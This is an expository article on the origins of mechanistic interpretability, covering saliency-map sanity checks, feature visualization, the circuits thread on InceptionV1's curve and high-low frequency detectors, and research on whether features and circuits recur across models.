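# The circuits thread and induction heads as founding results of mechanistic interpretability

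## Interpretability before 2020

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a neural network from its weights and activations. Researchers in the field commonly trace it to two results. The first is the circuits thread, a series of articles that a group at OpenAI began publishing in March 2020, which explained parts of an image classifier by reading its weights. The second is the discovery of induction heads, small mechanisms in language models that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head makes B more likely after the next A. Researchers at Anthropic, several of them from the OpenAI group, described induction heads in 2021 and 2022. Chris Olah, a leading figure in both projects, coined the field's name. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024), he did so to distinguish the new work from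 saliency maps, the heat maps over pixels that most people then meant by interpretability.

### Neurons, layers and loss

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by repeated arithmetic. Its basic part, the neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products and a constant. It outputs the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise:

$$a = \max(0,\ w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

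The cut-off at zero is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. If a neuron has weights of 2 and −1 and no constant, inputs of 3 and 4 give a weighted sum of 6 − 4 = 2, so it outputs 2. Inputs of 1 and 4 give 2 − 4 = −2, so it outputs 0. A layer is a set of neurons side by side, and their outputs, or activations, are the inputs of the next layer. Without the ReLU, stacking layers would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum.

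A network's weights are learned in training rather than set by hand. Training starts from random values and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the network's errors. That direction comes from the gradient, which measures how fast the error changes as each weight changes.

Networks for images mostly use convolution, which applies the same small grid of weights, such as 3×3 or 5×5, at every position in the image. A grid that detects vertical edges in the top left corner therefore detects them everywhere else. Each detector, or channel, produces a map of activations, one per position, and researchers usually call the entire channel one neuron or unit.

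The central network in this history is InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as an entry to that year's ImageNet competition, where it set a new record. It was trained on the 1.2 million labelled photographs of the ImageNet training set, and it takes a 224×224-pixel colour image and scores each of 1,000 classes. It has 22 layers with weights, most of them in nine modules that run convolutions of different sizes in parallel and stack the results. Layer names such as mixed3b and mixed4c refer to these modules. Through the layers, the grid of positions shrinks and the number of channels grows, from 480 channels on a 28×28 grid in mixed3b to 1,024 on a 7×7 grid at the top.

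A language model instead receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss at each position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is 0.69 nats when *p* is one half, 2.3 when *p* is one tenth, and zero when *p* is 1. Small differences in average loss matter more than they seem to, since a fall of 0.1 nats multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.1 at a typical position.

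To learn what a component contributes, researchers often ablate it, which means holding its output at a fixed value for every input and measuring how much worse the model does. The result can depend on whether that value is zero, the obvious choice, or the component's average output. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found to their surprise that using the average did more damage than using zero in their networks. Ablation can also miss a component's contribution if another component does the same job, because removing only one of them may change almost nothing.

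### Saliency maps and the sanity checks

A saliency map marks the pixels that matter to a network's decision. The simplest kind computes the gradient of a class score, such as the score for "junco" (a small bird), with respect to every pixel. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the score most. Raw gradients look like noise, so researchers devised many refinements. Guided Backpropagation throws away negative gradients at each ReLU, which gives crisp, attractive outlines. GradCAM works from the last convolutional layer and gives a coarse heat map. Guided GradCAM multiplies this heat map by the output of Guided Backpropagation.

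Researchers had no correct saliency map to compare others with, so they tended to favour methods whose maps looked sensible. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a much weaker requirement than correctness. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

They tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random ones, block by block from the output down, until every block was random. After each step they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. Second, they shuffled the labels of a training set and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of them. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

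Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the randomization test. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps barely changed as more of the network was randomized. Some other methods gave less clear results. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients over scaled copies of the image, the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once. The outline of the bird was still visible after several blocks had been randomized, so anyone judging by eye would have missed the breakdown.

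Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which involves no network, and got images strikingly similar to those of the failed methods. They explained the similarity using a toy network with a single 3×3 filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. In this network, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around it are active. That pattern stays the same across a flat patch of the image but changes at an edge, so the gradient map traces edges even when the filter is random.

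The verdict on Guided Backpropagation later turned out to be too harsh. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pointed out that a typical test image holds one object in the middle, which maps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight. To distinguish the two networks, they built a task in which each input was a pair of pictures, such as an espresso beside a baboon, and only one picture determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both pictures when applied to a random network but only the relevant one when applied to a network trained on the task, so the method does depend on the model at least sometimes. This result did not justify the old habit of judging maps by their looks, and it came after the circuits thread had begun. In 2018 and 2019 the failed checks still stood, and several other papers had also found saliency maps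 fragile.

### Pictures of what excites a neuron

Saliency maps also leave out everything between the pixels and the answer. Feature visualization instead examines neurons inside the network. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017), published in the online journal *Distill*, gave the standard account of the method. It begins with a chosen neuron and an image of random noise. It computes the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the pixels, which is the kind of gradient a saliency map displays, then changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats.

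Optimizing an image to excite a neuron, with no other constraint, produces a fine-grained pattern that excites the neuron strongly but resembles no real object. One remedy penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image as it develops. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes remain. Researchers can also restrict the search to images that a separate generative model could produce. This gives the most realistic images, but makes it hard to tell what came from the neuron and what came from the generator.

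An image built from noise to activate a neuron contains, in principle, only what raised the activation. The photographs that activate the neuron most contain other things as well. If they all show dogs on grass, researchers cannot tell from them whether the neuron responds to the fur or the grass.

A single image can mislead. The visualization of one unit in layer mixed4a had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images for the unit at once and added a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes and one curved upwards. The common element was fur texture. Photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose surface resembled dog fur. Other neurons could not be reduced to a single common element. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e responded to cats, foxes and cars, which made it an early example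 of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several unrelated things.

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) combined feature visualization with attribution, the general name for methods that assign credit for an output. They replaced each neuron's index number with its feature visualization, so that the activations at one spot in a photograph of a Labrador became a list headed by features such as "floppy ear", "dog snout" and "fur". Then they estimated each channel's contribution to a class score by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. A user could now ask whether the floppy-ear detector counted towards "Labrador retriever", rather than which pixels did. Because there were far too many activations to inspect individually, they also grouped neurons that fired together, although each image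 needed its own grouping.

The article ends with its authors' doubts, two of which matter for later work. They acknowledged recent research suggesting that many attribution methods were unreliable, though in their experience attribution between high-level features near the output was much more consistent than attribution to the pixels. They thought attribution was well founded between adjacent layers, where the relationship is essentially linear and where the circuits thread would later work. They had also chosen GoogLeNet because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful, and they did not know why. A good part of the early evidence for meaningful neurons therefore comes from a network selected for that property.

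### Do neurons mean anything?

Many researchers doubted that individual neurons represent meaningful features. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had found that random combinations of high-level neurons seemed as easy to interpret as single neurons. If so, an interpretable neuron is not special, and any meaning belongs to the layer as a whole.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this quantitatively in *Network Dissection*. They assembled images in which people had labelled about 1,200 concepts, mostly pixel by pixel, and measured how well the regions where each unit fired most strongly overlapped with each concept. Then they rotated a layer of 256 units, replacing every unit with a random mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, and the rest of the network can undo it exactly, so accuracy stays the same. But the number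 of distinct concepts that matched some unit fell by 80%. This is good evidence that individual neurons are special directions, at least in AlexNet, the older image network they used. It is weaker evidence that each neuron represents only one concept, since an overlap of just over 4% was enough to count as a match.

Even a neuron with a clear meaning might matter little to a network's performance. Morcos and colleagues, at DeepMind, scored units by how much more strongly they responded to one class of image than to the rest, then ablated them. In their convolutional networks, highly selective units were no more important than unselective ones, and in one set of networks they were less important. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed a unit that responded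 to beds from a network that classifies photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels. Losses in a few classes barely change an average over 365.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes training networks with a penalty on class selectivity. The networks did not need selectivity, and in some cases it even hurt performance, but this does not show what neurons do in networks trained without the penalty. Class selectivity is also a narrow measure of what a neuron represents. A neuron that detects curves would score low because curves appear in every class, and Morcos and colleagues had acknowledged that they did not test for features of this kind.

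The best-known sceptical result came from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which used images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and GoogLeNet chose it 31.2% of the time. This suggested that a "dog head detector" might just be a fur detector. The architecture did not force this preference, since another standard network went from choosing shape 22% of the time to 81% after training on pictures whose textures had been replaced with those of random paintings. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues observed in *Zoom In* (2020) that the belief that networks understood nothing beyond texture was quite common by then, though many of the sceptical papers had claimed less.

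The claim of a texture bias has since lost support. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that the mixed images spread texture across the background as well as the object, so texture took up an unfair share of the picture. They instead suppressed one cue at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they cut the image into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up local shape. The comparison is slightly uneven, because by their own measures the smoothing left about half the texture in place, while the shuffling destroyed more than four fifths of the shape. Still, a network that used only texture should have performed well on the shuffled images.

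All of this work was on images. Language researchers had only occasionally borrowed saliency maps. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that by 2019 these researchers were already linking individual neurons to sentiment and syntax, and linking attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, to grammatical structure.

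## March 2020: three claims about what is inside an image model

Researchers still disagreed about whether neurons meant anything when *Zoom In* opened the circuits thread in Distill on 10 March 2020. Olah and colleagues proposed studying InceptionV1 neuron by neuron and weight by weight. The network has around 10,000 neurons, which they considered manageable for a group effort. They compared the project to the introduction of the microscope, which let biologists see cells and study things that more careful zoology would never have revealed.

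### The claims and their definitions

The essay makes three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features, forming circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

A feature here is a number that the network computes from its input. Olah and colleagues expected it to track something a person could describe, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A direction is a weighted sum of the neurons in one layer. If the neurons have activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$, the direction with weights $v_1, \dots, v_n$ has the value

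$$f = v_1a_1 + v_2a_2 + \dots + v_na_n$$

A single neuron is the simplest direction, with one weight of 1 and the rest 0. Olah and colleagues mostly worked with single neurons and used other directions when a neuron was polysemantic. This definition includes the interpretable mixtures of neurons that Szegedy and colleagues had found. It also makes the first claim hard to refute, because a researcher who can't interpret a neuron can always look for a better direction.

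A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. The circuits in the essay often have fewer than a dozen features. In a convolutional network, each connection is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position of the two neurons. Activity in the earlier neuron at a given position excites the later neuron if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. Many neurons in InceptionV1 receive their input through two convolutions in a row. To simplify these connections enough to read them, Olah and colleagues multiplied the two convolutions together, ignoring the ReLU between them.

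Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann held that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that each cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of the organism. Biologists still accept these two claims. His third claim was that cells form much as crystals do, which Olah and colleagues called "horribly wrong". They thought a strong version of a belief was worth stating even if it might fail in the same way. They also meant their claims partly as advice on how to study networks, and such advice can be useful even if the claim behind it is false.

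### High-low frequency detectors

The essay's main example of a feature was the curve detector, which anyone might have expected to find in a vision model. High-low frequency detectors were a better test of whether researchers could understand a feature they had not expected. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert et al., 2021), a later article in the thread, describes them in full.

Frequency here means how finely the brightness varies across an image. Fur and feathers have high frequency, and a blurred background has low frequency. Fifteen neurons in layer mixed3a respond to patches with high frequency on one side and low frequency on the other, such as the edge of a hummingbird's head against an out-of-focus background. That makes them useful for finding the edges of objects in photographs. They also respond to boundaries within an object, such as the one between the brushed metal of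 an MP3 player and its shiny screen.

Schubert and colleagues began with feature visualizations and the photographs that most strongly activated each neuron. They then generated artificial images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, varying the angle of the dividing line and the ratio of the two patterns' frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

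This left open whether the network builds the detectors by combining earlier neurons that already prefer a certain angle or by spatially arranging earlier neurons with no preferred angle. The weights supported the second explanation. Most of the strong inputs to the detectors come from two clusters of neurons in the preceding layer, one responding to fine textures and the other to coarse ones. In a given detector, the fine-texture cluster has positive weights on one side of the grid and negative weights on the other, and the coarse-texture cluster has the reverse. Another detector uses the same two clusters with the pattern rotated to a different angle.

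Schubert and colleagues checked that the clusters were real using non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few recurring patterns. It recovered one pattern for each cluster. Tests with artificial textures confirmed that one pattern responded to high frequencies and the other to low, largely regardless of angle. A bottleneck in InceptionV1's architecture may have made the two patterns unusually clean, but similar ones appeared in networks without it.

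The next layer, mixed3b, uses the detectors mainly to find boundaries. Of the 20 neurons there most strongly connected to the detectors, eight respond to boundaries of some kind. These neurons often respond the same way whichever side has the finer detail, which makes sense if they detect where an object ends.

### Dog heads and cars

The high-low frequency circuit connects simple visual patterns. Olah and colleagues also described a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. InceptionV1 has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, so many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. The circuit works in three steps:

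1. Over three layers, one group of neurons detects parts of dogs facing left, and a mirrored group detects the same parts facing right.
2. At each stage, the two groups inhibit each other, so strong evidence for a left-facing head weakens the response of the right-facing detectors.
3. Later neurons receive positive weights from both groups and respond to a dog's head facing either way.

Olah and colleagues named the pattern "unioning over cases". The mutual inhibition makes it resemble the logical operation XOR (one or the other but not both) as well as OR.

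Position matters throughout the circuit. A neuron for a head with a neck responds to the head only on the side where it belongs, such as the left for a left-facing dog. In the final step, left-facing and right-facing heads excite the later neuron over areas that extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts can meet at the same point. A much cruder circuit could have responded to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, which is roughly what people who thought networks recognized only texture would have predicted.

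It is less clear how much the final neurons depend on these steps. Olah and colleagues noted that parts of heads also influence those neurons through routes that bypass the left and right groups. They planned a later article to test their explanation by editing the weights. Distill's list of articles in the thread has none on the dog-head circuit, so the case for their explanation rests on reading the weights.

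In the car circuit, a neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars by combining windows at the top of its field of view with wheels at the bottom. This neuron feeds into several neurons in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, and that layer has no equally clean car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. As long as dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place, later layers can still distinguish them.

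The network had separated cars from dogs, then mixed them again one layer later. This showed that a neuron can be polysemantic, like the cat-and-car neuron in *Feature Visualization*, even when the network has already learned to separate the things it responds to.

Such mixing undermines the method of reading circuits from weights. A positive weight from a wheel detector to a car detector is easy to understand, because wheels are evidence for a car. But if each of the two neurons has five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 connections between meanings, and a researcher cannot examine them separately. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" a trained network into neurons with one meaning each or to train networks that never mixed meanings.

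### Interpretability as a natural science

Even when a circuit looked clean, it was unclear what would count as good evidence for it. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* describes fields that have no paradigm, and Olah and colleagues thought interpretability was one of them. Its researchers did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge results. Those from deep learning tended to want a benchmark for interpretability methods, while those from human-computer interaction preferred to test whether explanations help users.

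Olah and colleagues proposed studying a network more as a biologist studies an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it. This is hard for an entire network, but easier for a circuit with a handful of parts. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when a weight changes. For example, if the account of the dog-head circuit is right, removing the negative weights between the left-facing and right-facing detectors should make the left-facing ones respond more to right-facing heads.

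Claims about individual circuits cover very little of a model's behaviour. Knowing how a few neurons detect dog heads does not explain why the network mistakes one photograph for another. Olah and colleagues expected that, with enough effort, researchers could break down claims about a model's behaviour into claims about circuits, but they had not yet done this for any complete behaviour. They also defended qualitative work against the charge that it was unscientific, citing Robert Hooke's drawings of cells, which were qualitative and changed biology. The comparison is fair for discovering features, since other researchers can look at the same neurons, but it is less helpful for explaining circuits, where a plausible explanation based on a few large weights may leave out the combined effect of many small ones.

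### Universality after 2020

The third claim had the weakest evidence, which Olah and colleagues called "anecdotal". They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several image networks, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and in models trained to recognize places rather than objects. Earlier researchers had shown that neurons in different networks can be highly correlated, but neurons that detect different features can also correlate, as a detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies would. A convincing demonstration would identify the same features in many models and then show that the same weights connect them.

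Schubert and colleagues provided partial evidence that similar features and circuits form in different networks, for one family of features called high-low frequency detectors. They found these detectors between 29% and 33% of the way through four networks. In the networks whose weights they factorized, the detectors combined a high-frequency and a low-frequency component in the same way. But they gave examples rather than a count of successes and failures across a large sample of networks.

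If universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and consult it for each new model. If it was mostly false, they would have to study a few important models in detail and hope that those models did not change every year.

#### A parallel in the mouse brain

Olah and colleagues wrote that it would be extremely strong evidence for universality if researchers first saw a feature in an artificial network and later found it in an animal. Some neuroscientists had suggested to them that high-low frequency detectors might be such a feature. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) reported something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*.

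Researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area for vision. Overnight, they trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses and used it to generate 20 images per neuron that differed as much as possible while producing at least 85% of the predicted response to the neuron's best image. The next day they showed these images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image, fairly close to the prediction.

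For many neurons, one part of the image always contained the same pattern, while the other could contain any section of a particular texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images that followed it. These produced 86% of the response to the earlier images, while images with the texture throughout produced only 31%. In 76.5% of neurons, the variable part had the finer detail. When the researchers filled the outlines of birds with striped patterns and ran the images through their model, 99.1% of the simulated neurons responded most to an image containing a boundary.

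Ding and colleagues wrote that this arrangement closely parallels high-low frequency detectors. The resemblance is more impressive because their method did not start from any particular pattern and because both kinds of neuron help find boundaries. Still, they did not compare the mouse neurons directly with those in InceptionV1. In ordinary photographs, the frequency in each part was only weakly correlated with the predicted response, with medians of 0.09 for the variable part and −0.14 for the fixed part. The finding supports the idea that the two systems share a solution for detecting boundaries, but it does not show that they use the same circuit.

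#### The same algorithm with different parts

Small mathematical tasks allow a stricter test, because researchers can work out everything the network does. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of finite groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members into a third. One example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 50 + 70 = 7 because 120 is one full turn plus 7.

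One way to do this sum is to turn numbers into rotations. Rotating by 50 steps and then by 70 ends in the same place as rotating by 7. For groups in general, matrices take the place of rotations, and the algorithm has three steps:

1. Convert the inputs *a* and *b* into matrices ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(*ab*), the matrix for the correct answer.
3. Score every possible answer *c* by the trace, or sum of the diagonal entries, of ρ(*abc*⁻¹). The trace is largest when *c* = *ab*.

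On the 113-hour clock, the score for *c* is

$$2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

where *k* sets how far the rotation goes with each step. The score peaks at the right answer for every *k* from 1 to 56, so a network could use any of these values, or several at once.

Chughtai and colleagues trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four random seeds for each. They also trained 50 networks on the group formed by the 120 ways to reorder five objects. All the networks they analysed used a version of this algorithm. In their main example, two sets of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores, and removing the rest left the loss unchanged.

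However, networks trained from different seeds used different sets of matrices. Most of the 50 networks used two sets, and the others used more. Simpler matrices were more common, but networks often learned complicated ones too. Chughtai and colleagues therefore distinguished strong universality, in which similarly trained models learn the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which they share only underlying principles. Their results supported the weak form and contradicted the strong one.

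Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that networks could learn quite different circuits for clock addition, a possible counterexample even to weak universality. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) revisits clock addition and concludes that universality may hold there after all. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still distinguishes the two forms, concluding that recurring attention patterns, features and circuits support weak universality, but that universality as a whole holds in some settings and fails in others.

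#### Neurons and features in language models

In language models, few individual neurons recur. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, that differed only in their random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens through each copy and, for every neuron in one copy, found the neuron in each other copy whose activity correlated with it most closely. With thousands of candidates, some neuron will correlate fairly well by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference, averaged over the other four copies, was more than 0.5.

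Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized GPT-2, or about 1.3%, passed the threshold of 0.5. In the small version, 4.16% passed. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledged that the threshold was arbitrary, but they had chosen the easiest conditions for finding matches, with the same architecture and training data. The neurons that passed usually had clear meanings. For instance, one responded to medical text and another to tokens just after a comma.

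These few neurons may matter more than their number suggests. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to five small GPT-2 models at three points in training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% to 5.71%, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point remained so at the next. Setting all the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while zeroing all the others had little effect. Taken literally, this means about 94% of the neurons hardly matter, which is surprising enough to need replication.

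Two models might have closely matching features even if their neurons match poorly, because they might spread the same features over their neurons differently. Researchers look for such features with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used them to compare Pythia-160M, a transformer like GPT-2, with Mamba, which has no attention heads. For each feature in Pythia, they found the most similar one in Mamba over a million tokens.

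| Comparison with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| Pythia with a different random seed | 0.76 |
| The same Pythia with a second autoencoder | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 compared with changing the seed. Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no similarity. However, the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to single tokens, and one would expect any two language models to represent common words and punctuation. More complex features matched less well.

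The bottom row also points to a problem with the method, since even two autoencoders for the same model learn different features. Paulo and Belrose found a larger difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), where autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds shared just 30% of their features. When two models seem to have different features, the difference may therefore come from the autoencoders.

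In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues asked instead whether features are arranged the same way in different models. They paired features that responded to the same text and tested whether features close together in one model were also close together in the other. Their measures ignored rotation, since two models could arrange the same features identically but along different axes. In the middle layers of several pairs of models, the arrangements were much more alike than when features were paired at random. However, Lan and colleagues had first discarded pairs whose features responded most strongly to entirely different tokens, and features that responded mainly to punctuation and similar tokens. Their scores therefore describe only the features that match and cannot show how many features two models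 share.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) uses this to revise the third claim, proposing that two models have the same features if some rotation lines up their directions. Its experiments on a small transformer and on Pythia-70M fit this proposal. If it is right, findings about activations should transfer between models more easily than findings about weights. That would be awkward for the circuits thread, which relied mainly on reading weights.

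#### Attention heads across repeated training

The largest recent test compares attention heads rather than neurons. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained 26 varieties of small language model from scratch, with 50 random seeds for most varieties and five for the largest. For each head, they recorded which earlier tokens it drew on in 100 prompts, then looked for the most similar head in the same layer of every other copy of the model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, heads in an eight-layer model averaged 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth.

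In general, the middle layers of the deeper models were the least consistent. The score of 0.70 is hard to judge on its own, because unrelated heads can have similar attention patterns and the scores fell as prompts got longer. The difference between layers is more informative, and suggests that a circuit in the middle of one model is a poor guide to the middle of another, even with the same design and data. The models' running internal state, to which all the heads contribute, was more consistent than the individual heads.

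Some kinds of head recur reliably. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) follows heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Within each size, these heads developed very similarly across random seeds, and the timing was also highly correlated between sizes.

Bali and colleagues also made heads more consistent by switching from Adam, a standard training method, to AdamW, a variant that shrinks the weights slightly at each step. In the deeper models, heads became clearly more alike across seeds, while the quality of predictions barely changed. How far circuits recur therefore depends partly on training choices that hardly affect a model's performance.

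## Curve detectors, the most thoroughly tested case

Researchers in the circuits thread tested their claims most thoroughly on ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, and most strongly to curves facing one way. Olah and colleagues picked them as a middle case between edge detectors, which most researchers accepted that networks contain, and detectors for ears or cars, which many doubted. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and only a few layers separate these neurons from the pixels, so researchers can follow every connection back to the image.

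Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, expected to need a week to understand the ten neurons and spent months on them. They pointed out that people who say a neuron detects curves may be making any of four claims:

- Causality: curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that often accompanies curves.
- Generality: it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
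- Purity: it has no second, unrelated function.
- Family: the ten neurons detect the same thing in different orientations, and together they cover all orientations.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves. Four rest on how the neurons respond to images and three on the weights.

### Generated images and photographs

In feature visualization, an image optimized to excite one of these neurons always contains curves. Cammarata and colleagues also rewarded differences between the images, as Olah's group had done with the dog-fur neuron, and still got only curves. This makes it unlikely that the neuron responds about equally to two unrelated things. It also supports the claim that curves cause the neuron to fire, because the optimization adds only what raises the activation. But feature visualization shows only what excites the neuron most. The neuron could respond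 weakly to something quite different, and weak responses are far more common than strong ones.

Robert Geirhos, who had led the 2018 study of texture bias, later helped show how large that gap can be. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), he, Zimmermann and colleagues built a unit that responded to feathers in photographs but produced a picture of a donut under feature visualization. They trained a small classifier to tell photographs from the synthetic images generated during optimization, which it did with 99.49% accuracy. Its output switched off one of two intermediate units, so that only the feather signal got through for photographs and only the donut signal for synthetic images. With a variant of this circuit, they could make the visualizations of units in InceptionV1's last layer show the Mona Lisa. Manipulating every visualization in that layer lowered the network's accuracy only from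 69.1% to 68.7%.

Nobody had tampered with the InceptionV1 that Olah's group studied, so a second test by Geirhos and colleagues is more relevant here. Because the network's last layer has one unit per class, researchers know what each unit should respond to. They compared the activity that a class's visualization caused in earlier layers with the activity caused by photographs of that class. Through the first two thirds of the network, the visualizations scored about 0 on a scale where two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0.

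They also proved that the problem is general. Suppose one knows only which inputs excite a unit most and least, and how strongly it responds to them. In the worst case, no method can predict its other responses better than always guessing the midpoint between those two extremes. They recommended feature visualization for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it.

These results don't refute the visualizations of curves. The test on the unmodified network covered only units at the very top, whose visualizations have to work through every layer, and the proof concerns what visualization can guarantee rather than what usually happens. But the argument does need support from the neuron's response to ordinary images. Cammarata and colleagues had the same worry in 2020 and turned to photographs next.

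#### One neuron across its whole range

"Curve Detectors" concentrates on neuron 379, which fires on just 11% of ImageNet images. To include images where the neuron doesn't fire, the paper samples them by the neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

| Weighted sum | Typical images |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Curves like those in the feature visualization |
| Weakly positive | Curves that are too flat, slightly misaligned or otherwise imperfect |
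| Near zero | Mostly straight lines or images without arcs, and some curves about 45 degrees off |
| Strongly negative | Curves more than 45 degrees off |

Many of the photographs that activated the neuron most strongly were of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To check this by attribution, Cammarata and colleagues multiplied each input's activation by its weight and turned the products into pictures. The pictures showed the curves in the photographs rather than anything specific to clocks. The check is not fully independent, because the products include the neuron's own weights, which favour curves.

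Hand labelling avoided that problem. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. His labels matched the activations well. The neuron also fired for many images he had not labelled as curves, but the attribution pictures suggested that many of these contained faint curves he had missed.

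Strong responses are so rare that they barely show up on a plot of activation frequency. Cammarata and colleagues therefore multiplied each activation level by its frequency to estimate how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. On this measure, an activation of 500 in one case out of 1,000 counts as much as an activation of 5 in one case out of ten. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images that made the neuron misfire. That may be right, but 55% is modest for a neuron that is supposed to detect only curves, and it is the weakest part of their case for purity.

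#### How much people learn from the same pictures

Researchers spend months on very few neurons. For most, they look at a feature visualization and some photographs that strongly activate the neuron, which Cammarata and colleagues considered enough to learn the basics. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured what people learn this way. Online workers saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then picked which of two new photographs would activate it more, a task where guessing would be right half the time. The main dataset has 76,000 answers about 767 units in nine models, the oldest of which is InceptionV1.

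When the example images were photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs in every model where they were tested. None of the newer models was easier to understand than InceptionV1, although the largest had 89 million parameters, compared with InceptionV1's 6.8 million, and some had trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. The two most modern designs seemed slightly harder to understand.

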